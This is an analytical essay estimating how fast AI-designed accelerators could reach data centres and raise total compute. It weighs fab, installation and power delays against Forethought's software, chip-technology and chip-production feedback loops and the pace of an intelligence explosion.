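The newest estimate is slightly higher. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the sales figures.

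Juniewicz and You measure new sales, while the formula uses growth in the stock. The two rates are equal if growth has been steady for long enough, and they are close at present. Li (2026) reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the stock grew by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the stock had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023.

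| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Relative compute after 6 months, k = 3 | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's stock since 2019 | 2.3 times | 10.0 months | 1.68 | 2.13 |
| Quarterly sales since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9.1 months | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| World stock, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6 times | 8.7 months | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| World stock since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7.0 months | 1.90 | 2.39 |

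The choice of growth rate therefore matters little compared with the size of the improvement and the share of output that switches to the new design.

### How large the improvement could be

A threefold gain is ambitious for a single design. It has to be measured against the chips that firms would otherwise have made at the same date, which would also have improved. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a threefold gain takes just over four years.

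The gain also depends on what is scarce. If a firm's wafer supply is limited, k should measure computing power per wafer rather than per chip. A design with two large dies can be twice as fast as a design with one but provide no more computing power per wafer. If money is the limit, price matters too. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much computing power per dollar as its H100, and Google's TPU v6e 5.9 times as much. Google's figure is so high partly because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, it is based on what Google pays its suppliers, while Nvidia's figures are based on the full price its customers pay.

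The gain from new hardware can also depend on the workload. Li finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. *Agentic inference*, as Li calls this work, depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. According to a Russian press report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one GB300 can do 8 times as much of it as Nvidia's older H200 in Epoch's model. Moving from the GB300 to Rubin brings only a further 2.2-fold gain. In Epoch's one check against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. An AI designer that knew which workloads mattered most could probably gain more by improving memory and links than by adding arithmetic units.

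### A gradual switch to the new design

The formula assumes that every factory changes over on the same day. In practice, output of a new chip rises over months, as OpenAI plans for Jalapeño through 2027. If the new design's share of output rises steadily from zero to 100 per cent over R months, then for any m up to R

relative compute = 1 + (k − 1) × [m − (1 − e^(−gm)) ÷ g] ÷ R

If sales grow 2.5-fold a year and the ramp takes six months, relative compute after six months is 1.40 instead of 1.74. If the ramp takes a year, relative compute after a year is 1.69 instead of 2.20.

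The first 10,000 accelerators would add less than 0.4 per cent to the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025, even if each were three times as powerful as Google's TPU v7. Epoch AI measures compute in H100 equivalents and counts a TPU v7 as about 2.3 H100s, so the 10,000 chips would equal 69,000 H100s. The industry had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

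The effect can be larger for one company. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, so about half of its chips at any time are less than six months old. If everything OpenAI added for six months were three times better, its total would be twice what it would otherwise have been. A fast-growing AI company with its own accelerator could therefore pull ahead long before the world's stock of chips had changed much.

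A foundry can give priority to only a small share of its wafers, so the expedited bound of just over three months applies only to the first batch. An industry-wide switch to the new chips would have to run at ordinary factory speed.

### Installation and electric power

Finished accelerators still need racks, power and cooling before they can run. Epoch assumes a gap of one or two quarters between sale and operation. A one-quarter gap would mean that about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, and a two-quarter gap would mean about 12 million were. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

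Nvidia now wants to do much of the work in advance. AI Central's *Some Assembly Required* describes a shipping container that holds seven racks with 504 Rubin processors, already cabled and tested. Nvidia claims that the container cuts deployment time at a site from about six months to 14 days, and its partners plan to ship the first ones in early 2027. Twenty containers would hold about 10,000 accelerators and, at 190 to 230 kilowatts per rack, would need about 27 to 32 megawatts.

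Ordinary chips also have to be installed, so the installation delay only moves L later and doesn't change the formula. An at-risk start at ordinary factory speed takes 184 days, and three months of installation brings the total to nine months. With priority at the factory and two weeks of installation, the first batch could be running in under four months. The usual sequence followed by three months of installation takes about 14 months.

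All of these figures assume that a building with spare power is ready. The largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is still longer than any of the three bounds for the chip, so a company that began looking for a site when its AI finished a design would have its chips long before it had a data centre to run them in.

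Where power is the limit, a new chip's value depends on its compute per watt. A 100-megawatt site can power 50,000 accelerators if each needs 2 kilowatts, with 1 kilowatt for the chip and 1 for the rest of the server, networking and cooling. This split matches Epoch's rule that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips.

| New accelerator | Power each, overheads included | Number at the site | Compute relative to the old site |
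|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times faster | 6 kilowatts | 16,700 | 1.0 |
| 3 times faster | 3 kilowatts | 33,300 | 2.0 |
| 3 times faster | 2 kilowatts | 50,000 | 3.0 |

The owner of a site that already uses all its available power can replace old accelerators with more efficient ones without waiting for a new power supply. The site loses the work the old chips were doing, so if the new chips do k times as much work per watt, the net gain per watt is k − 1 times the old output. An efficient chip is still worth more at a full site than at one with spare power, because the full site can't otherwise grow. A chip that triples its speed by tripling its power adds no computing capacity to a full site, although it would still need fewer racks.

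Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. This implies that compute per watt at the largest sites doubles about every 23 months. A threefold gain in compute per watt would equal about three years of progress at that rate.

Some new chips may also need more power and cooling than existing data centers can supply. A Rubin rack draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, compared with about 40 for an air-cooled rack two years earlier, according to AI Central. An AI designing chips for rapid deployment would probably accept a slower chip if it could run in operators' existing racks and cooling systems.

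### Forethought's three feedback loops

The most explicit account of how hardware delay affects AI progress is *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The paper divides AI's contribution to its own progress into three feedback loops. In each, better AI improves one input, and the improved input produces better AI.

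| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Delay in each trip | Room for improvement in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new leading model | About 10¹² |
| Chip technology | All research on computing hardware | Months to bring new technology into factories and many months to make the chips | About 10⁶ |
| Chip production | All labour that builds and runs chip factories | Years to build factories | About 10⁵ on Earth |

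*Effective compute* combines the amount of computing with how efficiently the software uses it. Training a model twice as efficiently on the same chips doubles its effective compute. The last column gives very rough estimates of how far each loop could go before it came close to physical limits.

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data they need to automate them. Chip research is more varied, and much of its know-how passes from master to apprentice in companies that don't build AI models. It also needs physical experiments, which makes it harder to check results automatically.

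An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI capability rises very fast because AI is improving AI. Forethought distinguishes one driven by software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" one that needs more chip production as well. Improving chips takes longer than improving software, so a software explosion would come first even if AI learned to do both kinds of research on the same day.

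Some improvements in chip technology take much longer to deploy than others. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, can improve them only by building new ones and installing them in factories, but Forethought notes that factories can often start printing a new chip design without delay. An AI-designed accelerator made on an existing process is therefore the faster kind of improvement, and the bounds of 3 to 11 months are consistent with Forethought's "many months".

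### Whether each loop would speed up

A companion note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, estimates how strong each loop is. It measures this with r, the number of times output doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling comes faster than the one before if r is above 1, while progress slows down if r is below 1.

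For software, the note's best estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and it puts the chance that the loop accelerates by itself at about 50 per cent. For chip technology, the note starts from Davidson's earlier compute-centric framework, which models AI progress through the growth of computing power and suggests an r of about 5 for all spending on hardware research. If people's thinking makes up 60 per cent of that input, r is about 3 for thinking alone. Better chips also allow the training of more capable models, which roughly doubles r to 6. The note then lowers r to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and somewhat further because experts think the current technology is near its limits.

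Davidson and colleagues estimate a 65 per cent chance that the chip loop would accelerate on its own and an 80 per cent chance that the chip production loop would. When loops work together, they add the r values, which raises the chance to 75 per cent for software and chips combined and to 90 per cent for all three loops. They call the note rough, and it does not account for regulation or other human limits.

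These odds need two adjustments before they apply to instant chip design. The figure of 5 is based on historical gains that came partly from new manufacturing processes, so better designs on one fixed process would yield less. Also, r measures how much hardware improves for a given amount of research, but it doesn't include the delay before the improvement arrives. If r is 1.2 for software and 4 for chips, the combined value is 5.2, but only the 1.2 has any effect until the first new chips are running.

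### Three scenarios

One of the three scenarios that Forethought considers fairly plausible is gradual. In it, software and chip technology together are not enough to accelerate progress. Growth starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only when robots build more factories.

In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a burst and then slows. Progress later picks up again through chips and factories, slowly at first because they have longer delays than software.

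In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. By the time software progress levels off, AI is capable enough to have shortened the delays in making chips and building factories, so there is no noticeable pause in progress.

Hardware delay sets the length of the pause in the bumpy scenario. The rapid scenario depends on AI removing most of that delay. In the gradual scenario, the years needed to build factories matter more than the months needed to make a chip.

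### The wait measured in software doublings

If software efficiency doubles every three months, it will increase eightfold in the nine months it takes to get the first new chips running.

Three months is a fast assumption for software's doubling time. Forethought says that effective training compute has recently doubled about every three months, but that growth comes from larger and better *AI supercomputers*, the huge groups of chips that train leading models, as well as from better software. Forethought cites an Epoch estimate that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the computing used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. Dividing 10 by 4.1 leaves a factor of about 2.4 a year for software, or a doubling roughly every nine months. A three-month doubling would therefore mean that AI had already made software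 research about three times faster.

| Wait from frozen specification to running chips | Software gain if it doubles every 9 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (physical bound, two weeks to install) | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 4 months (expedited bound, two weeks to install) | 1.4 times | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 9 months (at-risk start at ordinary speed, three months to install) | 2 times | 8 times | 512 times |
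| 14 months (current-practice bound, three months to install) | 2.9 times | 25 times | 16,000 times |

By the same method, total compute six months after an industry-wide switch to the chips is 1.74 times its ordinary level, or 0.8 of a doubling. Software takes about seven months to achieve the same gain if it doubles every nine months, ten weeks if it doubles every three months, and about three and a half weeks if it doubles every month.

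The comparison treats a doubling of compute and a doubling of software efficiency as interchangeable. That is reasonable for running AI models, but researchers also need compute for their experiments. If a shortage of chips is holding back software research, additional compute makes every later software improvement come sooner, so it is worth more than the table suggests.

### The case that chips would arrive too late

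If software improves fast enough, the whole jump could be over before any chip designed during it leaves the factory. How fast it would have to be follows from r. When AI does all the research,

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table starts with a doubling that takes three months. A thousandfold improvement is about 10 doublings, and a millionfold improvement is about 20.

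| r for software | Change in time per doubling | Time to 1,000 times | Time to 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 per cent longer | 74 months | 41 years |
| 1 | None | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 11 per cent shorter | 19 months | 25 months |
| 2 | 29 per cent shorter | 10 months | 10 months |

If r is 1.2, the best estimate, a thousandfold improvement in software takes 19 months. Chips specified at the start would be running by month 4 to month 14, well before the improvement was complete. They would arrive too late only if r were near 2 or if the first doubling took much less than three months.

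Two considerations strengthen the case that AI-designed chips would come too late for the software jump. First, the first AI systems able to speed up software research might still be poor chip designers. If r is 2 and AI can design chips instantly only after five doublings, more than eight months will have passed by then, and even the expedited route would deliver chips after the jump had ended. Second, compute would grow during the jump even without AI-designed chips. At today's growth rate, chips that people designed earlier would more than double the stock over ten months.

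The fastest row of the table is hard to believe. It ends with software doubling every few hours, while Forethought treats one doubling a day as a theoretical limit. Training a new leading model currently takes about three months, so much faster progress would have to come from changes to existing models. Forethought cites estimates that selected techniques applied after training improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute would. But these changes have diminishing returns, and once those set in, training time would again limit progress.

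The table also keeps r constant, but Davidson and colleagues expect it to fall below 1 as software approaches its limits. The last few doublings would then take longer than the table shows, leaving more time for new chips to arrive.

AI-designed chips would therefore come too late to contribute to a software jump that lasts a few months, but they could arrive in time if it lasts two years. We can't tell which to expect from the present evidence on r.

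### The case that chips decide what comes next

When software stops improving quickly, compute becomes the main source of further progress. If the stock of compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, a permanent threefold improvement in chips eventually lets the industry reach each level of total compute about 14 months earlier.

Better designs would be even more valuable if the industry could no longer expand so fast. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They can grow faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share. In Epoch's illustration, two companies start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. They would hold about 80 per cent within five years.

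After that, the leading companies could grow only as fast as total production. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require spending to more than double every year, even with chips getting cheaper. A better design is one of the few ways to get more computing from the same spending.

But slower growth also delays the benefit. If the stock grew only 1.5 times a year, a threefold better chip would put the industry almost three years ahead in the long run, but after six months total compute would be 1.37 times what it would otherwise have been. The old chips would outnumber the new ones for well over a year.

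A single new design cannot sustain progress for long either. Forethought thinks chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, but some of that would need new processes and new machines. Once an AI system has found the best design for an existing process, designing another chip instantly adds nothing, and further gains have to wait for factories. Progress would then pause for a long time, as in the bumpy scenario, with a modest rise in the middle of the pause when the new accelerators arrive.

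Dependence on chips would also affect who controls AI. Forethought expects a software explosion to favour whichever company or country already owned the most chips. If further progress needed new chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have more influence, because their companies control much of the supply chain.

### The case that AI shortens the wait itself

The waiting times above assume today's factories. Forethought argues that the loops with the shortest delays will produce more capable AI, which will then find ways to shorten the longer delays. In an appendix on theoretical limits, it considers what would follow "if chips can be made in a day".

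AI could help almost immediately by planning at-risk starts and negotiating for priority, which together account for the difference between the 11-month and 3-month bounds. With existing equipment, better planning cannot reduce the time below the physical bound of about seven weeks.

Making a chip in a day would require a different kind of factory. Printing 80 layers in 24 hours would leave 18 minutes for each layer. If the process had 1,000 steps, each could last 86 seconds, including transport to the next machine. The physical bound assumes 30 minutes for most steps on a lot of 25 wafers, and a single wafer might still need 10 minutes.

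Even if wafer processing fell from 31 days to one, a chip would still take about three weeks in total because of the first mask, packaging and bring-up. A factory could avoid masks by drawing patterns directly on the wafer with electron beams, but this would be slow. A machine that takes 12 hours to draw one mask would take about 30 days to draw just one layer of similar complexity on 60 dies.

A superhuman engineer might invent far faster chipmaking machines or a way to build circuits without layers. Somebody would then have to build the new equipment, test it and install it in a factory. The first such factory would take as long as Forethought's chip production loop, which Forethought estimates at years today. AI and robots could also shorten construction, but they would start with present-day machines and suppliers. The first chips after a software jump would therefore almost certainly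 come from existing factories.

Forethought uses biology as evidence that very fast production is possible. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and each new fly contains a working brain, so nature can assemble computing matter quickly from simple materials. As Forethought acknowledges, this does not show that a factory could make general-purpose chips as fast, because a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software. Forethought presents the one-day chip as a possible limit rather than a forecast.

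Making chips faster also doesn't mean making more of them. Total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, or about 0.25 per cent a day. To double it in a day, factories with today's throughput would have to make chips 400 times better than current ones, four times the improvement that Forethought thinks the current paradigm allows. If a new process cut the wait from three months to one day but left output unchanged, a threefold better chip would arrive three months sooner, but it would still take another six months to raise total compute by 1.7 times.
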